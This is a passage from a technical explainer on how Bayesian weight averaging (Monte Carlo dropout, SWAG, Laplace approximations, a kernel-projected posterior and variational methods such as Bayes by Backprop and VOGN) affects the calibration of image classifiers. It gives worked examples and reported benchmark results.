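Suppose that a varies from draw to draw with a normal distribution of mean m and variance s². The model average is then the mean of sigmoid(a), which has no exact formula but a good approximation:

mean of sigmoid(a) ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

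Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trace it to work from the early 1990s. The derivation has three steps:

1. Replace sigmoid(a) with Φ(λa), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and λ = √(π/8). The two curves are very similar and have the same slope at a = 0.
2. Average Φ(λa) over the normal distribution of a. This integral has an exact solution, Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²s²)).
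3. Use the approximation from the first step in reverse to turn Φ back into a sigmoid.

With m = 3 and s² = 4, the square root is 1.60, so the lead shrinks from 3 to 1.87 and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.87. Calculating the average numerically gives 0.870, compared with 0.867 from the formula.

The square root plays the same role as the temperature T in temperature scaling, but it depends on the image through s². Consider four images with the same mean lead of 3:

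| Variance s² | Effective temperature | Confidence of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 2.70 | 0.75 |

Temperature scaling would give all four images the same confidence for any T. With two classes, it can never change which of two images has the higher confidence. Averaging can change this order, so it may also help to separate right answers from wrong ones if s² is larger on the images the network gets wrong.

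In this two-class approximation, averaging can only lower confidence, because the square root is never below 1. It therefore cannot correct an underconfident network, whereas temperature scaling can do so with a temperature below 1. The approximation also never moves a probability across 0.5, so the top class is the same as the one given by the mean logit. Actual sampling in a network with many classes can change the top class, which is how averaging can improve accuracy.

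With many classes, averaging can raise confidence. Suppose the leading class has a probability of 0.27 and the rest is spread over 999 others. If only the leading class's logit varies, with s² = 4, the same formula applies to that class against all the others together, and averaging moves its probability towards 0.5, to about 0.35. The same variation lowers the leading class's probability when it starts above 0.5.

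For a softmax over many classes, the average has no closed form even if the logits are normally distributed. It can be estimated by sampling the logits, which takes little compute compared with running the whole network again. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid sampling by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class. They apply the formula above to each class and divide the results by their sum.

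### Three controls on the effect

**The width of the weight distribution.** If the logit is roughly linear in the weights over the range of the draws, its variance is

s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ dⱼ Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where dᵢ is the rate at which the logit changes with weight i. These rates depend on the image, which is why s² does too, and a later section covers images far from the training data. Doubling the standard deviation of every weight makes s² four times as large. In the example with m = 3 and s² = 4, this would lower the confidence from 0.87 to 0.75, while halving the standard deviations would raise it to 0.93.

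Researchers often choose the width of the distribution from which the weights are sampled. Kristiadi and colleagues analyse a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, whose width depends partly on the width of the prior. In their two-class approximation, a wider prior always lowers the network's confidence. As the prior's width goes to zero, the confidence returns to that of the trained network. They warn against choosing a very wide prior, because it makes the network underconfident on ordinary images. If researchers tune the width on held-out images, part of any improvement in ECE may come from this tuning, as it does with a fitted temperature.

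**Correlations between weights.** Suppose a logit with mean 3 is the sum of two weights, each with variance 2. If the weights vary independently, the logit's variance s² is 4 and the confidence is 0.87. With a correlation of 0.9, s² rises to 7.6 and the confidence falls to 0.82. With a correlation of −0.9, changes in the two weights mostly cancel, so s² is only 0.4 and the confidence is 0.94.

Two weights can be negatively correlated when the training data determine their sum quite precisely but constrain each weight only loosely. A method that keeps the individual variances and ignores the correlation would then make the network too uncertain. But a full covariance matrix for the weights of a ResNet-50 would contain about 330 trillion different numbers, so practical methods have to leave out most of the correlations or compress them.

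Averaging over more draws lowers the expected confidence or leaves it unchanged. In the example with three draws, a single draw has an average confidence of 0.73. The three possible pairs have confidences of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55, which average 0.63, and all three draws together have a confidence of 0.60. Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that the expected loss of an averaged prediction never rises with more draws if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The largest probability is also a convex function of the prediction, as the inequality above shows, so the same proof covers confidence.

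NLL and the Brier score are convex, so more draws can only improve their expected values. Classification error is not convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. Mattei and Garreau tested Monte Carlo dropout on a small network that distinguished melanomas from harmless skin growths. As they added draws, NLL fell steadily, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that an average of unlimited draws would classify correctly and fell on the rest.

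Averaging over sampled weights does not guarantee a lower ECE, because lower confidence can reduce or increase it. For example, Wieczorek and colleagues measured a lower ECE with two draws of a ResNet-50 than with four. Using few draws also makes each averaged probability noisy. With M independent draws, its standard deviation is at most 0.5/√M, which is 0.25 for four draws and 0.05 for 100.

### What exact Bayesian inference would guarantee

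Suppose nature drew the true weights from the prior and then generated every label, in the training data and afterwards, from the network with those weights. If one then computed the posterior predictive distribution exactly, it would be calibrated. By definition, its probability for a class is the true probability of that class given the image and the training data. Let P̂ be its confidence, Ŷ its top class and Y the true class. Then

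Suppose the confidence P̂, averaged over sampled weights, equals P(Ŷ = Y | x, D), the probability that the predicted class Ŷ matches the true class Y given the input x and the training data D. The classifier is then calibrated, meaning that P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p. This is because the probability of a correct prediction among cases with confidence p is the mean of P(Ŷ = Y | x, D) over those cases, and each of these probabilities equals p.

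This is Guo and colleagues' definition of perfect calibration. This calibration holds on average over the true weights and training sets that the prior and model could produce, rather than for each possible set of true weights. It would even hold for shifted images if the same true network still generated their labels.

Draws from an exact posterior are not calibrated, so the result is consistent with the argument about calibrated draws. For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery's formula shows that if the average has S = 0, the draws must have a mean S of 2V, so they are overconfident whenever they disagree. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of this on CIFAR-10. On some test images, the draws switched between giving the true class a probability near 1 and near 0.

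The guarantee requires a correct prior, a correct model and an exact calculation. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) makes a similar point about credible regions, the sets of parameter values that are plausible under a Bayesian analysis. These regions have their stated long-run accuracy if the prior and the model are both correct, but can mislead if the prior is wrong.

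Researchers usually give each weight a normal prior centered on zero because it is convenient, not because they believe it is accurate. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference on a set of film reviews, where three families of prior gave ECEs of 0.024 to 0.029, though this doesn't show that any of them was correct. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior shrinks as the data grow. But a ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for every ImageNet training image, so this result gives little reason to expect the prior's influence to be small there.

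The Bayesian argument for calibration assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true label probabilities for every image. If none does, more data may not improve calibration. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) explains that credible regions are then generally miscalibrated even in very large samples. Ordinary training also departs from the Bayesian model. Batch normalization, which standard ResNets use, makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch. With random augmentation, the training loss no longer corresponds to a proper likelihood.

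Earlier work had found that Bayesian neural networks did better with a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than the one Bayes' rule prescribes. If the correct posterior needs narrowing to work well, something is wrong with the prior, the model or the calculation. Data augmentation may explain the finding, because the advantage disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier work's code without it.

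Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to get closer to the exact posterior than practical methods do. The method simulates a particle sliding over the posterior, and it samples from the exact distribution if it runs for long enough. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They replaced batch normalization and left out augmentation to keep the model valid. Some weights still failed a standard test of whether separate runs had reached the same distribution, although about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed.

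Averaging predictions over weights sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave underconfident predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images, while an ordinary network was very overconfident. Deep ensembles and a simple variational method, which treats all the weights as independent, were the best calibrated. Yet of the other averaging methods, the variational method's predictions were the furthest from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This suggests that a closer approximation to the posterior is not necessarily better calibrated.

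## Weight distributions built from an ordinary training run

Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and the Laplace approximation all start from a network trained in more or less the usual way. To get a distribution over weights, dropout reuses the random noise of training, SWAG uses the path the weights take late in training, and the Laplace approximation uses the shape of the loss around the final weights. All three then average predictions over weights drawn from that distribution, so they differ mainly in how widely the draws spread and in which directions.

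| Method | Starting point | Extra work before use | Work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | a network trained with dropout | none | one pass through the network per draw |
| SWAG | trained weights and the training images | several more epochs (passes through the training images) | one pass per draw |
| Laplace, last layer only | trained weights and the training images | measuring the curvature of the loss | one pass, then cheap sampling of the logits |

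### Monte Carlo dropout

At each training step, dropout sets a random selection of the values inside a network to zero, so that the network cannot come to depend on any one of them. After training, users normally switch dropout off and multiply the weights by the probability of keeping a value. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on:

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay.
2. For a test image, draw a random mask of zeros and ones and compute the class probabilities.
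3. Repeat with fresh masks and average the probabilities.

Zeroing an input to a layer has the same effect as zeroing every weight attached to it, so each mask amounts to a draw of the weights. Seo, Seo and Han (2018), in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*, write the draw as

w = θ ⊙ ε,

where θ holds the trained weights, ε is the mask and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry.

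The Bayesian reading comes from variational inference, which looks for the distribution q in some simple family that is closest to the posterior. It does this by minimising

−Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the average training loss of networks drawn from q, and the second measures how far q is from the prior. Dropout training estimates the first term with one mask per image and uses weight decay in place of the second. Seo and colleagues note that the two objectives match only if the prior is suitable and q is approximated by a mixture of Gaussians.

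Averaging over dropout masks lowers confidence more when the evidence inside the network conflicts. Suppose there are two classes, the top logit leads by 3, and each contribution to that lead has an even chance of being dropped. The remaining contributions count double, so the average lead stays at 3. If the lead is the sum of three contributions of +1, the averaged confidence is 0.89. If it is the sum of nine contributions of +1 and six of −1, the averaged confidence is 0.76. Without dropout, the confidence would be 0.95 in both cases.

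The size of the drop also depends on the dropout rate, which the researcher chooses. In the case with fifteen contributions, the variance of the lead is 15 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.8 at a rate of 0.05. A true posterior usually narrows as training data accumulate, but the dropout masks stay equally random unless the researcher changes the rate.

Seo and colleagues found good evidence that the spread across masks carries information about accuracy. They tested a 16-layer VGG network with dropout and a ResNet-34 with stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks and leaves only their shortcuts. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the averaged prediction fell steadily as the variance across draws rose. Its confidence also fell, but this does not show that it fell by the right amount.

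The reported gains in calibration are uneven. Maddox and colleagues added dropout before every weight layer, used held-out images to choose a dropout rate of 0.05, and averaged predictions over 30 dropout masks. They combined dropout with weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with weight averaging alone.

| Network and data | ECE, averaged weights | ECE, averaged weights with dropout |
|---|---|---|
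| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.0408 | 0.0284 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0087 | 0.0094 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.1514 | 0.1108 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.0684 | 0.0574 |

VGG-16 gained the most but remained badly calibrated on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.5%. Some of these changes may come from training with dropout rather than from averaging over masks. For a 164-layer ResNet, none of the three dropout rates tried gave reasonable performance, and its CIFAR-100 entry is blank. Standard ResNets contain no dropout, so users of pretrained ImageNet weights would have to add it and retrain.

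Architecture seems to matter in other tests as well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The more accurate network, a VGG16 variant that first picks a broad category and then a specific garment, was markedly overconfident, while GoogLeNet, which runs filters of several sizes in parallel, was better calibrated. Averaging over dropout masks can also lower confidence too far, as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment with mixup, where averaging nearly doubled the ECE.

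Seo and colleagues use the spread of predictions across masks to train a network that has fixed weights and needs only one pass at test time. For each training image, they mix the usual loss with a second loss that pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. The second loss gets more weight when predictions vary more across masks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this lowered the ECE of VGG-16 from 0.346 to 0.053 and that of ResNet-34 from 0.067 to 0.027, and accuracy rose by one to two percentage points.

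### SWAG

SWAG stands for SWA-Gaussian, and SWA for stochastic weight averaging, an earlier method that averages the weights a network passes through late in training. Maddox and colleagues keep this average as the mean network and fit a Gaussian around it:

1. Start from trained weights and continue training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling.
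2. Take snapshots of the weights at regular intervals. Update a running mean of each weight and of its square. At the end, the means give the mean network w̄, and the mean square minus the squared mean gives each weight's variance.
3. For each snapshot, store its deviation from the running mean. Keep only the last K deviations, as the columns of a matrix D.
4. Draw new weights as

   w = w̄ + (1/√2) · S z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D z₂,

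   where S is the diagonal matrix of the weights' standard deviations. The vector z₁ contains one standard normal number per weight, and z₂ contains only K of them.
5. Refresh the batch-normalization statistics, compute the class probabilities, and repeat from step 4. Average the results.

The z₁ term moves each weight independently, while the z₂ term captures correlations by moving all the weights together along directions in which they moved during training. Either term alone would supply the full variance of the weights, so the formula halves the variance of each.

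Step 5 is easy to forget. Batch normalization uses stored means and variances of the values inside each layer, which were computed with the old weights. When Maddox and colleagues skipped refreshing these statistics on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-100, the NLL was significantly worse.

SGD estimates the gradient from small batches, so its steps are noisy. Training quickly pulls the weights back where the loss rises steeply, but they can drift farther where it is flat. If one direction has twenty times the curvature of another, with equal noise in both and a small learning rate, the variance of the weights is about twenty times larger in the flatter direction. The same is true of the posterior. SWAG can therefore use the path of the weights to get the posterior's shape roughly right without computing any curvature.

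The argument applies only approximately to real networks. It assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but Maddox and colleagues found a direction with strong downward curvature in a trained 164-layer ResNet. In theory, the spread of SGD matches the posterior at a particular learning rate, but in their networks this rate was about ten times too large to use. Because the learning rate affects the width of the fitted Gaussian, that width may be wrong, and they suggest choosing the rate using held-out images.

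For ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues started from pretrained PyTorch weights and trained for ten more epochs, taking four snapshots per epoch. They stored 20 deviations plus the mean and mean square of the weights, which take as much space as 22 copies of the weights, or about 2.3 gigabytes for a network the size of ResNet-50. They then drew 30 networks and refreshed the batch-normalization statistics of each on a random tenth of the training images, which adds up to three passes over the training set. Every test image must go through all 30 networks. In a test on CIFAR-100, about three draws were enough to match the NLL of the mean network, but accuracy became stable only at about 30.

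**Results on ImageNet.** SWAG roughly halved the ECE of the mean network or better, with almost no change in accuracy.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ordinary SGD weights | 78.39% | 0.8716 | 0.0478 |
| | averaged weights | 78.92% | 0.8682 | 0.0605 |
| | SWAG, diagonal only | 78.96% | 0.8584 | 0.0566 |
| | SWAG | 79.08% | 0.8205 | 0.0279 |
| | averaged weights with a temperature | 78.92% | 0.8226 | 0.0183 |
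| DenseNet-161 | ordinary SGD weights | 77.79% | 0.9094 | 0.0545 |
| | averaged weights | 78.60% | 0.8655 | 0.0509 |
| | SWAG, diagonal only | 78.59% | 0.8559 | 0.0459 |
| | SWAG | 78.59% | 0.8303 | 0.0204 |
| | averaged weights with a temperature | 78.60% | 0.8359 | 0.0190 |

The ordinary weights are not quite a fair baseline, because they did not get the ten extra epochs. The averaged weights are a better one, since SWAG uses them as its mean. Compared with the averaged weights, SWAG lowered ECE by 0.033 for ResNet-152 and by 0.031 for DenseNet-161. ResNet-152's accuracy stayed at 0.79, and if the network was overconfident in every bin both before and after, its mean confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.82. The draws therefore lowered the confidence of an overconfident network, as the theory predicts, but not by enough to match its accuracy.

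These ECEs use 20 bins, apparently of equal mass, since Maddox and colleagues average the gaps without weighting them. With equal-mass bins, the noise floor for 50,000 images is about 0.006, so the improvement over averaged weights is much too large to be sampling noise, but the gap of 0.0014 between SWAG and a single temperature on DenseNet-161 could be. The ImageNet results all have a stated standard deviation of 0.0000, which suggests single runs, so we can't tell how much repeating the extra training would change them. The single temperature gave the lower ECE for both networks, and SWAG gave a slightly lower NLL.

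The diagonal variant of SWAG drops the term with z₂ and gives each weight its full variance independently. Its ECE was only 0.004 to 0.005 lower than the mean network's. The individual weights vary about as much as in full SWAG, so most of full SWAG's additional improvement must come from correlations between weights.

Suppose a logit's lead has a mean of 3 and is the sum of ten weights, each with a variance of 0.1. If the weights vary independently, the variance of the lead is 1 and the averaged confidence is 0.93. If they always moved together during training, the variance calculated from the snapshots' deviations is 10. SWAG averages these two variances to get 5.5, which lowers the confidence to 0.84. In a network with millions of weights, independent changes cancel out much more completely. Maddox and colleagues found that the diagonal variant had almost no variance along the main directions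 of the SGD path.

Modelling the correlations between weights can make calibration worse. For the 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, full SWAG had an ECE of 0.059 and the diagonal variant 0.024, although full SWAG had the lower NLL. This may be because the full version's weight distribution was too wide and made the network underconfident.

SWAG also samples weights only near one trained network. Forty snapshots span at most forty dimensions of a weight space that has tens of millions, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a randomly chosen direction.

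**Looking for flatter regions.** A draw can land where the training loss is low but rises sharply nearby, and such weights often do worse on new images. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore replace the loss in the posterior with the worst loss within a distance ρ:

q(w) ∝ exp(−λ · max L(w′)) · p(w), with the maximum over all w′ within ρ of w.

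Here L is the training loss, p(w) is the prior and λ sets how much the data count. Two weight settings with the same prior and the same loss of 0.1 are equally plausible under the ordinary posterior. If the highest loss near the first is 0.5 and the highest near the second is 0.2, the new posterior favours the second by a factor of exp(0.3λ). Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy, ECE and NLL for flat-seeking versions of both SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout.

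### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs no snapshots. It takes the trained weights w* as the peak of the posterior and measures how sharply the posterior falls away from them. Near the peak,

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | D), which describes the curvature. The right-hand side is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. With a single weight, a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 1/4.

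This only works if the curvature is positive in every direction, which is usually false for deep networks. Most users therefore replace H with the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix plus a term for the prior:

H ≈ Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Λᵢ Jᵢ + αI.

Jᵢ is the Jacobian for training image i, a table of how fast each logit changes with each weight. Λᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and 1/α is the prior variance. With two classes, Λᵢ is p(1 − p), so it is 0.25 for an image with a predicted probability of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.98. A network whose predicted probabilities on its training images are close to 0 or 1 therefore gets a wide weight distribution, unless the prior is narrow.

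The full matrix is far too big for a ResNet-50. A diagonal version keeps one number per weight. A Kronecker-factored version, or KFAC, builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs.

**Why the plain form underfits.** Sampling weights from this Gaussian and running the network with them often gives poor predictions even on the training images. A network with two weights shows one cause. Suppose its logit is w₁w₂ and training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 2, so the logit is 4 and the confidence 0.98. A small increase in one weight and an equal decrease in the other hardly changes the logit, so the Gauss–Newton matrix has no curvature in this direction and the Gaussian is as wide there as the prior. But for a change of t the logit is

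(2 + t)(2 − t) = 4 − t².

At t = 2, the logit is 0 and the confidence is 0.5. If t has a standard deviation of 2, the average logit is also 0. The weights that leave the prediction unchanged lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 4, but the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that touches this curve at only one point. Large networks have many such directions.

**Linearized Laplace.** The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature for a network whose logits are linear in the weights. The linearized form therefore uses such a network for its predictions too:

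f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*).

In the example, the linearized logit is 4 + 2t − 2t = 4 for every t, so the problem disappears. If C is the covariance of the weights, the logits for an image x are normally distributed with mean f(x, w*) and covariance J(x) C J(x)ᵀ. One can sample these logits directly, or use the two-class formula from the previous section with m equal to the trained network's lead. For a ResNet-50 and one ImageNet photograph, the Jacobian J(x) has 1,000 rows of 25.6 million numbers, so software has to work with products of J(x) and vectors instead of storing the full matrix.

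**Last-layer Laplace.** This option needs less computation because it fixes all the weights except those of the last layer. The logits are linear in these weights, so linearizing the network involves no approximation. For a ResNet-50, the Jacobian then consists of the 2,048 features the network computes from the image. The last layer still has about two million weights, and their full covariance would contain about two trillion distinct entries, while the two Kronecker factors need only about five million. An obvious weakness of last-layer Laplace is that it ignores any uncertainty about the features.

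Plain sampling can work with a narrower Gaussian. Maddox and colleagues tested KFAC-Laplace without linearization and tuned its scale on held-out images for every network and data set. On CIFAR-100 it reduced ECE from 0.187 to 0.078 for VGG-16, from 0.101 to 0.016 for the 164-layer ResNet and from 0.048 to 0.038 for the wide ResNet. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Part of the improvement may come from the tuning itself, so these results give little evidence about whether the curvature alone would have given the right amount of uncertainty.

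### The kernel-projected posterior

Linearization removes one cause of underfitting, but ignoring negative correlations between weights can bring the problem back, as the previous section explained. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the logit of the only training image is their sum. If the label fixes this sum exactly, each weight has a posterior variance of 0.5 and the sum has a variance of 0. A diagonal approximation gives the sum a variance of 1, so the draws disagree on the training image and no longer fit it. Leaving out correlations had the opposite effect in SWAG, where it made the draws agree too much.

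In 2025, a group at the Technical University of Denmark proposed a posterior that keeps all these correlations. It gives zero variance to changes in the weights that alter any of the linearized network's predictions on the training images. The remaining changes form the kernel, or null space, of the training Jacobian, and they keep the variance of the prior. If P is the projection onto the directions with zero variance and the prior variance is 1, the covariance is I − P.

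Every draw then gives the same predictions on the training images as the trained network, so no draw can underfit them. On a new image, the variance of a logit is the squared length of the part of its gradient that lies in the kernel. The variance is therefore high when the logit depends on combinations of weights that the training images did not determine. In the two-weight example, the logit of a new image has a variance of 0 if it also depends only on the sum of the weights, 0.5 if it depends only on the first weight, and 2 if it depends only on their difference.

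This is an exact Bayesian posterior only if the network is linear in its weights and the labels contain no noise, and neither is true of a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

**Sampling by alternating projections.** Computing P directly would mean inverting a matrix with one row for every training image and class, or 1.28 billion rows for ImageNet. The group avoids this as follows:

1. Draw a random vector of changes to the weights from the prior.
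2. Take a small batch of training images and remove the part of the vector that would alter their predictions.
3. Do the same for the next batch, and so on through the training set.
4. Repeat the whole sweep until the vector stops changing, then add it to the trained weights.

Each correction can partly undo earlier ones, but the vector converges to the set of changes that satisfies every batch. Memory use is manageable when the number of weights is much larger than the number of training images times the number of classes. Each sweep in a draw then takes about as much computation as one training epoch.

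The group tested calibration on four ten-class data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), Fashion-MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results below include a variant that needs less computation because it preserves only the loss on each training image instead of all ten outputs.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
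| Trained network | 0.952 | 0.894 | +0.058 | 0.422 |
| Kernel-projected posterior | 0.952 | 0.894 | +0.058 | 0.422 |
| Loss-preserving variant | 0.701 | 0.855 | −0.154 | 2.643 |
| SWAG | 0.914 | 0.865 | +0.049 | 0.445 |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 0.944 | 0.894 | +0.050 | 0.406 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.934 | 0.872 | +0.062 | 0.465 |

The kernel-projected posterior left the network exactly as overconfident as before. On the other three data sets, its confidence, accuracy and NLL also matched those of the trained network to within 0.001. It avoided underfitting but did not improve calibration on ordinary images. The variant that needs less computation made the network strongly underconfident on average on CIFAR-10, with an NLL worse than the 2.30 obtained by giving all ten classes equal probability.

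The published ECEs and Brier scores from this test cannot be right as labelled. The trained network on CIFAR-10 is listed with an ECE of 0.703 and a Brier score of 1.698. Its mean confidence is 0.952 and its accuracy is 0.894, so its ECE must be at least 0.058 and, even if every wrong answer had a confidence of 1, at most 0.154. By similar reasoning, its Brier score cannot exceed about 0.31. A confident ten-class network would get a Brier score near 1.7 against shuffled labels, so one possible cause is a mismatch between predictions and labels. The other columns are consistent with each other.

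The size of the networks may explain why the projection changed so little. In related tests on CIFAR-10, the group used a ResNet with about 200,000 weights. The 50,000 training images have ten outputs each, and the resulting 500,000 conditions could leave the weights almost no freedom to vary. The variant that needs less computation imposes only 50,000 conditions, so the weights can vary in far more directions, and its predictions changed a great deal.

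ImageNet would raise the same difficulty. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, which would be subject to 1.28 billion conditions, so an exact kernel might contain no directions. In practice, most directions have only a tiny effect on the training predictions, so someone has to choose a threshold below which an effect counts as zero. The largest network the group tested was a Swin transformer with 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet. They used a compressed approximation of its main directions and measured how well the variance identified images of unknown classes, but they did not measure calibration for this network.

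## Weight distributions learned during training

Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and the Laplace approximation get a weight distribution from largely ordinary training, while other methods train the distribution itself. Variational methods adjust a mean and a width for every weight until networks drawn from the distribution fit the training images well. Markov chain methods add noise to the training steps so that the weights move through the posterior, and save some of the weights along the way. Both usually require training a network from scratch, so they are less convenient than applying SWAG to downloaded weights.

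### The variational objective

Variational methods minimise the objective introduced with Monte Carlo dropout, but their q is usually a Gaussian that treats all the weights as independent. The objective comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the posterior, which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over draws from q. Bayes' rule splits this divergence into three terms:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D).

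Nobody can compute the last term for a deep network, but it does not depend on q. One can therefore drop it and minimise

L(q) = N · E_q[average training loss] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where N is the number of training images and the loss is the NLL. For a single weight with mean m and standard deviation s, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the divergence is

KL = ½ (m²/τ² + s²/τ² − 1 − ln(s²/τ²)).

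The term with m² acts as weight decay on the mean, as *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out. The logarithm makes the divergence grow without limit as s approaches zero, so the distribution cannot collapse to a single value. The expected loss pulls the other way, because a wide distribution produces more draws with poor predictions. If the average loss is a parabola with curvature h, the two forces balance at

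s² = 1/(N h + 1/τ²).

The Laplace approximation gives the same variance in this case, but it differs from variational training when the loss is not a parabola. In the earlier example of a network whose logit is w₁w₂, the Laplace Gaussian is wide along a direction in which the loss has little curvature at the trained weights, so weights drawn far from the trained ones predict badly. Variational training computes the loss at the drawn weights, so it learns a narrower distribution.

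Treating the weights as independent causes a different error. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the total training loss rises with a curvature of 99 as their sum moves away from its best value. The exact posterior gives the sum a variance of 0.01 and the difference a variance of 2. The best Gaussian approximation with independent weights has to give each weight a variance of 0.01 to keep the sum narrow, so the sum and the difference both have a variance of 0.02. Weights drawn from this approximation fit the training images, but their predictions vary far too little on a new image whose logit depends on the difference.

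### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to minimise this objective with ordinary training software. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, stores two numbers per weight, μ and ρ, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for each weight.
2. Set w = μ + σε, where σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) is positive for any ρ.
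3. Compute f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
4. Calculate the gradient of f with respect to μ and ρ, and move both a small step downhill.

All the randomness is in ε, which has no trainable parameters, so the gradient can pass through step 2 as if it were another layer of the network. The software computes the usual gradient for w once and uses it in the gradients for both μ and ρ, unchanged for μ and multiplied by ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) for ρ.

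When a network is trained on small batches, the loss for each batch should include only part of the divergence from the prior. Splitting the divergence equally among batches gives the right total, but Blundell and colleagues had good results with a share that halves from one batch to the next, so that the prior matters most at the start of each pass through the data. They also tried learning the prior's parameters during training, but this gave worse results. The prior has so few parameters that it quickly adapted to the poor initial weights and then kept the network near them.

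### Why larger networks were difficult

Learning a mean and a width for each weight doubles the number of trainable parameters in a ResNet-50 from 25.6 million to 51.2 million, and the widths are hard to learn. The gradient for a weight's width σ is the weight's ordinary gradient times ε, the random noise used to sample the weight, which changes sign at random. If σ is 0.004, the loss has a curvature of 0.05 for that weight, and the gradient varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.01, the useful part of the product averages 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002, and the noise is fifty times larger. Averaging the noise down to the size of the useful part would take about 2,500 steps.

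The divergence term can also outweigh the loss on the data. A classifier that gives every ImageNet class a probability of 0.001 has a total loss of about 8.8 million on the 1.28 million training images. Narrowing every weight of a ResNet-50 to half its prior width adds about 8.1 million to the divergence, even if all the means stay at zero. The objective can therefore be lower when many weights stay close to the prior, where they contribute mostly noise and the network underfits.

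In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) used Bayes by Backprop to train LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on CIFAR-10. After 800 epochs it reached 64.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.045. With Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, the same network reached 67.7% and 0.021 in 210 epochs. They could not train any of their larger networks with Bayes by Backprop.

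### VOGN on ImageNet

Their alternative, Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN), appears to have been the first variational method to train a large network on ImageNet. It replaces the noisy gradient for the width with an estimate of the curvature. For each weight, VOGN squares each image's gradient, averages the squares over the batch, and keeps a running average of the result. It divides the step for the mean by this estimate and calculates the variance from the same estimate, using the formula for a parabola above.

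The updates resemble Adam's, so Osawa and colleagues could use the usual training techniques, including momentum and batch normalization. They trained a ResNet-18 on 128 processors, each with its own draw of the weights, which averaged out much of the sampling noise. At test time they averaged predictions over ten draws of the weights.

| Training method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Seconds per epoch |
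|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.79% | 1.38 | 0.067 | 44 |
| Adam | 66.39% | 1.44 | 0.064 | 44 |
| OGN (VOGN without sampling) | 65.76% | 1.60 | 0.128 | 63 |
| VOGN | 67.38% | 1.37 | 0.029 | 76 |

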